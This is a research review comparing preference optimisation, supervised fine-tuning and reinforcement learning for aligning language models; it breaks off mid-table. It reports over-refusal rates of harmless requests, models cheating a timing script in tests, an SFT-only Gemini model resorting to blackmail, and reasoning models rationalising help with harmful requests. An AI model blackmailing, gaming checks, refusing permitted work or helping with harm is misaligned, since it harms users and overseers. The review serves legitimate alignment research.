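Chen and colleagues found that models trained on preferences mostly do not give chosen responses a higher probability than rejected ones, although the training loss suggests they should. The low ranking accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat was typical. Three other models trained on preferences, two of them with DPO, ranked 40% to 42% of the same pairs correctly, or 53% to 54% after a correction for length. Accuracy was also below 60% on most other datasets.

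Even perfect training would not always produce the right order. Chen and colleagues derived the result of ideal training from the share of raters who prefer the chosen response:

ideal ratio of chosen to rejected = reference ratio × (share who prefer chosen / share who prefer rejected)^(1/β)

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the chosen response and β is 0.1. Ideal training then multiplies the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. If the reference model made the rejected response 100 times as likely as the chosen one, the rejected response would still be more likely after training. But this effect is fairly small. For typical values of β, ideal training would give an accuracy of 73% to 99%, and the real models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of that.

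Most of the shortfall comes from pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The DPO loss measures change relative to the reference model, so it can fall a long way before the ranking changes. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 50 higher than the chosen one, as can easily happen when the chosen response is much longer. The loss starts at 0.69. With β at 0.1, narrowing the gap from 50 to 30 reduces the loss to 0.13, although the ranking is still wrong. To reverse the ranking, training must bring the loss below 0.007, and by then the weight on the pair's gradient is about 75 times smaller than at the start.

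Chen and colleagues saw this when they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF. When the loss on new data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model had originally ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the gap in pairs already in the right order. More training corrected more pairs, but only after the model had begun to overfit.

Ranking more pairs correctly doesn't necessarily make a model a better assistant. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, the share of comparisons that the model's answers won. Once the model had moved far from the reference, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that training too hard on a fixed set of pairs damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. DPO therefore separates good responses from bad ones relative to where the model started,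 but it rarely does so in absolute terms, and forcing it to may do harm.

### When the good response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, give one reason to expect this. They divide each response's probability by its probability under the reference model and compare how sensitive the loss is to each ratio. If the chosen response's probability has doubled and the rejected one's has halved, the loss is four times as sensitive to a further change in the rejected ratio. Suppressing the rejected response then reduces the loss more easily than promoting the chosen one. The argument is purely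 theoretical, and it does not explain where the lost probability goes.

Part of the answer is what Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70%, the chosen answer 20%, another answer 9% and the rejected answer 1%. Now take one step that only pushes the rejected answer down. Each other logit rises in proportion to its answer's probability, so the favourite gains most:

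| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 70% | 80% |
| Chosen | 20% | 14% |
| Other | 9% | 6% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The rejected answer already had almost no probability, yet the step lowered the chosen answer's probability by six percentage points. DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, which cancels this effect if both answers are single tokens with independent logits. In long responses the cancellation is incomplete, because the two responses have different contexts after the first token where they differ. Ren's thesis attributes the squeezing effect to badly applied downward pushes. The effect is worst when the rejected response is already very unlikely.

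Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that DPO can make good responses less likely even when they are single words. They trained models to prefer one word over another in reply to a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "No" was among the words that became more likely.

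The logits in these models were not independent. Suppose a model rates words only by how negative they are, with 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". It can raise "No" relative to "Never" only by becoming less negative in general, which favours "Yes" most. If the model starts with "No" at 80% and the other two at 10% each, a large enough shift gives "No" 13%, "Never" 0.2% and "Yes" 87%. The loss has improved greatly, because "No" is now 59 times as likely as "Never", up from 8 times. Real models represent words with many features, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same principle applies. The features that the chosen and rejected responses share cancel out, and training moves the model along the remaining difference.

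Training on bad responses as well as good ones can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models solely to refuse unsafe requests. They had each model write two responses to every prompt, labelled refusals as better than other responses, and used a reward model to break ties. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

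The chosen response was a refusal whenever the model had written one, so the labels were not wrong in the usual sense. But a pair of refusals contains no information about whether refusing is right. SFT on the same chosen refusals would at least have raised their probability.

### What the newer fixes achieve

One remedy is to choose the pairs more carefully. Razin and colleagues scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are. On UltraFeedback, groups of pairs with higher scores caused larger falls in the probability of chosen responses, whereas the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other predicted very little. For the unsafe requests, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (after correcting for length), most of which contrasted a refusal with compliance. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead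 of lowering it. Adding an SFT term to the loss also raised the refusal rate, but by less.

Most fixes from 2025 and 2026 change the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) compared several losses on a toy problem in which DPO drove the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response towards zero. DPOP, which penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability, prevented that fall but did not raise the probability. Adding an SFT term raised it, as did the paper's own method, which limits the influence of the rejected response. *MaPPO* (2025) uses prior knowledge about the responses to reduce how strongly training lowers the probability of the rejected one.

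*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) instead weakens this push only where it does damage. It multiplies the rejected response's term in the loss by a number that is close to 1 while the response has a reasonable probability, and falls towards 0 once its average probability per token drops below about 10%. Mouiche and Bahi compared this method with earlier fixes on Pythia-410M, a very small model, using HH-RLHF. The table shows changes in log-probability from the SFT model.

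| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| More SFT first, including on rejected responses | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift (weaker push on all rejected responses) | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO (a fixed target for the gap) | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO (fixed targets for the implied rewards) | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
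| Gradient-gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

A change of −11.9 means that DPO made the average chosen response about 150,000 times less likely. The new method reversed this, though Cal-DPO had already done almost as well in late 2024. Both produced a smaller gap than DPO. But much of DPO's larger gap came from suppressing responses that were already very unlikely, which greatly harmed everything else.

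The problem is also less general than these figures suggest. In LLaMA-7B, ordinary DPO lowered the chosen responses' log-probability by only 0.06 on the same data and raised it by 1.13 on UltraFeedback. In Qwen1.5-7B, a model of similar size, DPO lowered it by 6.24 on HH-RLHF, so size alone doesn't determine how large the drop is. The new method raised the probability of chosen responses in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

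It is less clear how much this improves what models write. AI judges preferred the gated versions' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but on only 30 prompts. Mouiche and Bahi leave tests of safety to future work. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence on ability, using a similar method with a 72-billion-parameter model that reads images. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, SFT scored 71.8%, ordinary DPO 71.1% and their method 74.6%. Their method also trains the model on fresh rejected responses that it generated itself, so the change in the loss may not account for the whole gain.

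These repairs make it safer to train on bad responses, but only Razin and colleagues tested whether models then refused unsafe requests more often. Their best results came from pairs containing one refusal and one compliant response.

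## What reinforcement learning adds

A model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) or a similar loss learns from stored text, much of which it would never write itself. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from responses it has just written. RL often gives better results, but researchers disagree about why and how general the advantage is.

### One update

At each update, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and a scorer gives each one a number. The scorer may be a reward model or an automatic check. The training software then compares each score with the average:

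advantage = score − average score of the samples for this prompt

Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the model's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, more strongly the further the advantage is from zero. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL algorithm, works this way but also adjusts for how much the scores vary.

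In the earlier example, two of the four answers to the teacher's question about scams scored 1 and two scored 0. The average is 0.5, so the good answers have an advantage of +0.5 and the bad ones −0.5. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on filtered responses ignores the bad answers.

Developers often add a penalty to limit how far the model drifts. Jiang and colleagues write the overall goal as:

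goal = average score − β × divergence from the starting model

If good responses score 1, bad ones score 0, and β is 0.5, the ideal model's odds of giving a good response rather than a bad one are e² (about 7.4) times the starting model's.

RL has three features that SFT lacks. It trains on responses the model wrote, so it corrects mistakes the model actually makes. It makes bad responses less likely instead of only leaving them out of the training data. And the scorer can grade as many new responses as the developer can generate.

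The example with two levers shows why the bad responses matter. The right lever always pays out, and the left one pays out half the time. If the model starts by pulling each equally often, filtered SFT leaves it pulling the left lever a third of the time. In RL, the average score from the same start is 0.75, so a successful left pull has an advantage of +0.25 and a failed one −0.75, which average −0.25. RL therefore makes left pulls less likely even though half of them succeed, and further updates continue the decline.

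Lowering the probability of bad responses is also probably safer in RL than in DPO. The squeezing effect is worst for responses that are already very unlikely, and RL trains on responses the model samples, which rarely include those.

### Errors that build up

Jiang and colleagues note that small errors compound in SFT, as they do in older forms of imitation learning. Demonstrations usually show a task going well, so they contain little about what to do after a mistake.

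Suppose an AI agent needs 100 steps to finish a task and makes an error in 1% of steps while its situation resembles the demonstrations. If it recovered immediately each time, it would average one error per task. Suppose instead that the first error puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it gets half of the remaining steps wrong. It would then average about 19 errors in a 100-step task and 58 in a 200-step task. Training on the agent's own attempts would include these unfamiliar situations, so the agent could learn to recover from them.

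It's less clear that this argument applies to a single written response. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a language model normally can't delete what it has written. But it can still write a correction. Qi and colleagues used SFT to teach a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer.

### When judging is easier than writing

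Swamy and colleagues mainly studied a different question, which is what RL can add when the reward model is trained on a fixed set of preference pairs. The reward model's scores can't contain any information about human preferences that was not in the pairs, and sampling new responses adds none. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, RL through a reward model and direct training on the pairs produce the same model. One condition is that the reward model and the model that writes the responses can represent the same set of preferences.

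In practice, the results differed. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, first with SFT and then with human preference pairs for about 93,000 posts. They trained one version on these pairs with ordinary DPO. For another, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, had the SFT model write 25 summaries of each post, and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. They then trained on the new pairs with the same DPO loss and number of steps.

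With GPT-4o as the judge, the version trained on the new pairs had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed about the same with only part of the human data. The same procedure also improved a model already trained with DPO, with no further human labels.

The researchers tested several possible reasons for the gap. A second pass of ordinary DPO did not close it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used to generate new pairs barely helped, so the number of samples was probably not the cause. Both versions had the same penalty on drift, so the penalty is also an unlikely explanation.

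Their preferred explanation is that judging is often easier than writing. A network can judge a route through a maze by checking that the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it has to pick the right turn at every junction. A network may therefore need fewer examples to learn to judge than to learn to write, and RL can then find responses that the judge scores highly. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the writing model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the writing model.

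If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they used two-word summaries, and the new pairs added about one percentage point at most. Second, they scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a hidden reference summary. A judge would need to know the reference to score summaries accurately, and a model that knew the reference could write it out. The new pairs brought no improvement in this second test.

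These are good tests, because either could have contradicted the explanation, but they cover only summarisation and fairly small models. The explanation also implies that direct training would match reinforcement learning if it had enough preference data.

Swamy and colleagues sampled the new summaries in a single batch before training on them, so the new pairs were still a fixed dataset. Training may therefore get much of the benefit without scoring responses along the way, if the model being trained writes the responses and a good judge labels them.

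By the same reasoning, RL may add little to simple refusal decisions, because writing a refusal is about as easy as recognising that one is needed. The paper predicts a larger benefit for agentic tasks and others that need long-range planning.

### Stored and fresh preference pairs

Other researchers also found that preference training works better on fresh responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports that neither the coverage nor the quality of the stored data alone explained the difference. Models trained on stored pairs were better than models trained on fresh samples at telling which of two responses people preferred, but worse at writing responses. This fits Chen and colleagues' warning that ranking accuracy is a poor measure of a model's quality.

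Stored pairs may also reinforce bad behaviours of the model that generated them, according to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026). The paper studies a method between ordinary DPO and continuous RL that collects a new batch of pairs after each model update.

A scorer can label any number of fresh responses, but its labels may become less accurate as training changes the model. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a weaker language model to label preference pairs for a stronger one. This is highly effective with stored pairs, but according to the paper, it may work less well on the stronger model's fresh responses unless developers keep updating the scorer.

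### Applying a rule in a new setting

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) is the best-known comparison of how SFT and RL generalise. In a card game, a model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but the test prompt set their values to 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use commands such as "left" and "right" instead.

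Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then continued training it with either SFT or RL, using the same amount of compute for each. The table shows results in the changed settings, as the share of correct steps in the two rows with new commands and as success rates in the other rows.

| Test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
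| Cards shown as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, new commands | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images, new commands | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card images, new suit colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

SFT lowered every score, and in text navigation it nearly eliminated an ability the model already had. The likely cause is underspecification, since every training example fitted both "face cards count as 10" and "use the values in the prompt". But the RL models also trained with only one set of values, so their training scores did not distinguish these rules either. RL may have done better largely because it interfered less with the starting model's ability to follow the prompt.

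Without any initial SFT, RL failed completely on the card game because the scorer could not use the pretrained model's rambling responses. RL also could not restore performance in changed settings after too much SFT. Its gains depended heavily on letting the model revise its answers after feedback from a checker. With up to ten checks, RL improved the text card score under the new values by 6.0 percentage points, compared with 0.5 with one check.

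In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) challenge the general claim that SFT memorises. They fine-tuned pretrained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning, which Chu and colleagues' examples lacked. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B had improved at mathematics but gained little on other subjects and become worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, performance on many of the other tests fell at first, then rose above the starting level, so stopping early would have made it look as if SFT doesn't generalise.

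The training data also mattered. The table shows Qwen3-14B's final scores on subjects other than mathematics.

| Training data | Science questions (GPQA) | Programming | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Human solutions of mixed quality | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
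| A number game with long reasoning | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

The number game closely resembles Chu and colleagues' card game, since in both the player combines given numbers to reach a target. SFT on number-game examples with long reasoning improved performance in science and programming, probably because the model learned to try an approach, check it and backtrack. Such gains depended on the model's ability. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test after training on the mathematics data with long reasoning, and its responses stayed long.

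Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same starting model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better overall, because the two methods used different amounts of compute and GRPO depends heavily on how the reward is designed. SFT also had an advantage because it trained on solutions written by a larger model.

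*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for an explanation in the training data. It filters that data to try to close the generalization gap between the two methods in models that read images.

SFT generalised in a partly harmful way when Ren and colleagues trained three models on mathematics with long reasoning. All three reasoned better but became much more likely to help with harmful requests. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning had a much smaller effect on safety. The models' responses often justified helping, for example by claiming that a request was "for educational purposes". Such justifications appeared in 67% of responses after training with long reasoning, 31% after training without it, and 6% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to persist in the face of obstacles and treated their own refusals as obstacles.

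### Staying close to the starting model

Training can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with the new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated tasks. With RL, the model improved at the new task and kept nearly all its earlier performance, whereas SFT achieved similar improvement only with a much larger loss of that performance.

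How much the model forgot depended on how far its responses to the new task had moved from the starting model's. In a small experiment with images of digits, this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method the researchers used. In the language models, it explained 71%.

A toy case shows why RL tends to move a model less than SFT does. Suppose a model solves a problem by method X 40% of the time and by method Y 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. RL that makes both methods more likely in proportion would produce a model that uses X 80% of the time and Y 20% of the time. SFT on a teacher's demonstrations that all use Y would produce a model that always uses Y. Both models always succeed, but the divergence from the starting model is 0.69 for RL and 2.30 for SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL finds the always-successful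 model closest to the starting one.

They also tested which feature of RL was responsible, using the chemistry questions:

| Method | Who writes the responses | Pushes bad responses down? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model being trained | Yes | Little |
| Training on correct samples only | The model being trained | No | Little |
| SFT | An outside source | No | Much more |
| SimPO, a loss on preference pairs | Outside sources | Yes | Much more |

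How much the model forgot depended on where its training responses came from. Training only on the model's own correct samples, which amounts to rejection sampling repeated throughout training, preserved its earlier abilities about as well as GRPO did.

Even an ordinary SFT dataset can reduce forgetting if its responses are close enough to what the model would write. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated the correct labels that would change the model least, and SFT on these caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on data from a model already trained with RL matched RL's results. The researchers tested only moderately sized models and don't know why changing a model more causes more forgetting.

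If the same pattern holds for refusals, fine-tuning a model on its own answers should preserve its refusals better than fine-tuning it on answers from another source, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not test this. Most evidence comparing SFT with RL comes from tasks such as mathematics, programming and games, where a program can often check the answer. The results may not carry over to how a model treats people or whether it tells the truth under pressure, because these are harder to score.

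### Supervised targets on the model's own responses

On-policy self-distillation lies between SFT and RL, and researchers have tested it on safety. The model answers a harmful request, and a second copy of it reads the same answer together with extra instructions about refusing. At each token, the second copy (the teacher) gives its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the first copy (the student) towards them:

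loss = sum over the student's tokens of the divergence between teacher and student

The student never sees the extra instructions. It has a target for every token, as in SFT, but it trains on its own outputs, as in RL. The method needs harmful prompts and a set of instructions, but no reward model or written demonstrations. It still falls outside "labelled data alone", because the teacher assesses the student's new outputs throughout training.

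Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, identified two problems with this method. First, when a student has already written much of a harmful answer, the teacher often fails to steer it back to safety. They therefore start with short responses and lengthen them only when the teacher can steer at least 75% of them back. Second, the teacher's instructions also change its style, so much of the loss has nothing to do with safety. To address this, they train only on the roughly 2% of tokens where the teacher turns towards caution, such as writing "Wait" where the student would begin to comply.

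The table averages their results for three reasoning models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 0.9% | 68.0% |
| SFT on safe examples (STAR-1) | 91.0% | 21.7% | 65.4% |
| SFT on self-generated safe responses (ThinkSafe) | 81.0% | 3.2% | 66.4% |
| RL (GRPO) | 88.1% | 9.7% | 65.9% |
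| Basic self-distillation | 84.4% | 5.4% | 66.8% |
| EOPSA | 95.1% | 9.0% | 67.6% |

EOPSA had the best safety score and came closest to preserving the models' reasoning, but it refused more harmless requests than basic self-distillation did. Most of that increase came from the DeepSeek model, where refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.4% to 14.6%.

SFT on STAR-1 was slightly safer than RL on average but caused more than twice as much over-refusal. ThinkSafe, which also uses a fixed dataset, caused the least over-refusal of any method, though it was less safe. This suggests that over-refusal depends more on the responses in the training data than on the choice between SFT and RL, but the methods also used different amounts of data.

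In one test, Liu and colleagues trained the smallest model only on tokens where the teacher began to consider risks. These averaged fewer than one per response, yet the model's rate of safe responses rose from 54% to 89%. The teacher was the original student model prompted with the extra instructions, so the corrections came from the model itself.

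## Measured comparisons of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on aligned behaviour

Few studies compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on honesty, safety and misbehaviour, and their results conflict. In most, the RL model also had another advantage, such as extra labels or an earlier round of SFT, so a better score can't be attributed to the training method alone.

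### InstructGPT in 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT work included an early comparison of GPT-3 before fine-tuning, after SFT, and after SFT followed by RL. Labellers preferred the SFT model to GPT-3, and the RL model to both. They chose the largest InstructGPT model over the largest GPT-3 model in 85% of comparisons, and preferred even an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

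Other measures did not improve so steadily. These are OpenAI's published averages across model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Responses that invent information | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Responses suitable for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |

SFT accounted for nearly all of the fall in toxicity. RL doubled the score on TruthfulQA, which SFT had not improved. But the RL model invented information about twice as often as the SFT model.

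Ouyang and colleagues found that how toxic InstructGPT's text was compared with GPT-3's depended on the prompt. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT seems to have learned to follow instructions more than to consistently avoid toxic text.

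The RL model also learned from far more human judgement, because it was trained on the labellers' rankings as well as their demonstrations. OpenAI did not train a model directly on the same rankings, so the experiment shows that the extra labels and RL helped together, but not how much RL contributed.

### Reasoning about written rules

By 2024, OpenAI was using both methods to teach its reasoning models a written set of safety rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the process, which starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful:

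1. Put the relevant safety rules in front of each prompt, and have the model write out its reasoning and a response.
2. Have a reward model that can see the rules discard the weaker examples.
3. Delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules itself.
4. Continue with RL, using the same reward model to score new responses.

In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for an untraceable way to take payments and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The trained model decodes the request in its reasoning, recalls the rule against helping people evade the police, and refuses. The finished model, o1, was better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) and at answering XSTest's harmless questions. That comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't separate the effects of supervised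 fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

OpenAI also ran ablations, which are training runs that leave out one part of a method. The paper's introduction, reproduced in the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3*, concludes that supervising the reasoning gives the model a strong starting point and that RL then refines its safety reasoning. The same reward model filters the SFT data and scores the RL responses, so both stages apply much the same standard. The ablation is therefore a fairer test of the training method than the InstructGPT comparison.

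*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025), a later experiment with a similar design, trained a vision-language model to check its own draft against a safety policy and revise it. The original model responded safely 43.9% of the time, averaged over three kinds of jailbreak. RL alone raised this to 81.6% and SFT alone to 90.2%, while the two together came close to 100%.

The gap was widest on a jailbreak called MML-M, where RL alone reached 59.5%, SFT alone 90.5% and the combination 97.0%. This is probably because RL can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally, while the SFT examples showed the model how to review a draft against a policy, which it might rarely have done unprompted. In this experiment, labelled data produced most of the improvement and RL added to it.

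### Safety training for reasoning models

Models that write out long reasoning are often less safe than ordinary chat models. On AttaQ, a set of questions meant to provoke harmful answers, a reward model scores each response from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer responses. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) found in *Beyond SFT* that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 0.35 on questions about deception, compared with 0.91 for a standard Qwen chat model of the same size and design. Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without reasoning, fell from 0.90 to 0.71 on these questions with reasoning on.

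Jia and colleagues then trained reasoning models on three public datasets of safe responses with written-out reasoning. They compared this training with CPO, which contrasts safe and unsafe reasoning, and with RL. Their second safety test, AIR-Bench, measures how often a model refuses requests in 314 risk categories. The last column shows each model's average score on GPQA's science questions and three mathematics tests.

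| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, no safety training | 0.37 | 0.26 | 54.5% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 52.7% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 50.6% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 54.5% |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 52.0% |
| RL on STAR-1's prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, no added training | 0.73 | 0.40 | 67.7% |
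| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 64.7% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 59.9% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 68.1% |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 64.9% |
| RL on STAR-1's prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 68.5% |

RL had the best safety scores and the best average reasoning score for both the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B. But the choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice between SFT and RL. For the DeepSeek model, scores on the AttaQ safety benchmark after SFT ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 depending on the dataset, and RL scored only 0.02 higher than the best of these. SFT on the SafeChain dataset made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe.

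Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT often damages reasoning. Their figures support this for SafeChain and R2D-R1, but STAR-1 left the average reasoning score unchanged in one model and slightly higher in the other, although it lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score from 49.2% to 47.5%. When both methods used the R2D-R1 dataset, CPO did at least as well as SFT on both safety tests and damaged reasoning less in both models. Some of the benefit of going beyond SFT may therefore come from using bad examples, even without RL.

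RL's remaining advantage over SFT on STAR-1 is hard to interpret. RL used the same prompts but took its scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on a large collection of preference labels that the SFT model never saw. Neither safety test includes harmless requests, so RL's higher refusal rate on AIR-Bench could partly reflect more refusal in general. When Liu and colleagues included harmless requests, RL caused less over-refusal than SFT on STAR-1 but had no clear advantage in safety or reasoning. They suggest that RL can damage reasoning because it usually scores each response as a whole, without showing which step was unsafe.

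SFT also transferred poorly to a different kind of model. Training on STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite began with a higher score, but the DeepSeek model overtook it, so Granite still had room to improve. DeepSeek-R1 had written STAR-1's responses, and Jia and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model gave these responses higher probabilities than Granite did. They suggest that Granite learned less because the text was unfamiliar. RL, which used none of that text, improved Granite's safety in most categories.

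To find out why RL preserved reasoning, Jia and colleagues measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". These words often mark a point where the model could change course.

| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Entropy on harmful requests | Entropy on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| After SFT | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| After RL | 0.09 | 3.00 |

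They argue that RL made the model more decisive about harmful requests while leaving it free to explore different approaches to mathematics, whereas SFT also reduced that exploration. The pattern is suggestive, but the SFT model's lower entropy had not made it worse at these problems. It scored 46.9% on the same mathematics competition, slightly above the original model's 46.3%.

### Models where RL changed little

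Google DeepMind reported the strongest evidence against a large role for RL in June 2026. Its researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned them on Gemini's own SFT data, without the later stages of training. They then compared these models with the versions Google had released, using several kinds of test:

- dilemmas in which the model could make a misaligned choice, with a second measure of whether it seemed to know it was in a test;
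- harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful;
- a programming task in which the model had to speed up an algorithm and could cheat the timing script instead;
- 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, with automated checks for unwanted behaviour.

The SFT-only and released models behaved very similarly across the tests. The researchers had not expected this and concluded that SFT is a good stage for changing Gemini's behaviour. They caution that the result may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini. The automated checks on user prompts also produced many false alarms, which could hide small differences.

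The SFT-only Gemini 3 Flash in the filtering experiments still resorted to blackmail, so similar scores are not necessarily good ones. The experiment also tested only what the later stages added after SFT, not what RL could achieve from the pretrained model or with rewards aimed at these behaviours.

Despite this result, Gemini's behaviour may still owe much to RL earlier in its history. Google DeepMind did not report who wrote the responses in its SFT data. If an earlier model wrote them after its own RL training, SFT could have passed on behaviour that RL originally produced. Labelled data alone would then be enough to teach the new model, but making the labels would still have required RL.

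SFT also had the larger effect in experiments on political and social opinions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked models 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3-3B on WildChat, its rate of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, almost entirely within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca barely changed the neutral rate but raised the supportive rate by 15 points. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and the model apparently learned to do the same.

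Further training on UltraFeedback's preference pairs usually had a smaller effect. DPO changed no stance by more than 13 points on the three topics reported in detail, but the RL algorithm PPO raised support on climate questions by 20 points, and SimPO, another preference method, raised it by 27. Bhatia and colleagues say the effect was generally modest because the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt mostly took the same position. When they built pairs with clearly different positions, preference training could also change the model's stances.

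This may explain the Gemini result. A later training stage may leave a behaviour unchanged because its rewards or labels rarely depend on that behaviour, not because the method can't change it. Google DeepMind has not published enough about Gemini's later training to test this explanation.

### Supervised gains after reinforcement learning

Since most developers use RL after SFT, a supervised improvement is of limited use if RL removes it. Kutasov and colleagues tested this at Anthropic with four versions of a model in the same class as Claude Haiku:

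| Version | Documents about Claude's constitution | Fine-tuning before RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | General chats and tasks, with a little safety data |
| 2 | Yes | The same general data |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality examples of harmless behaviour |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's values and beliefs |

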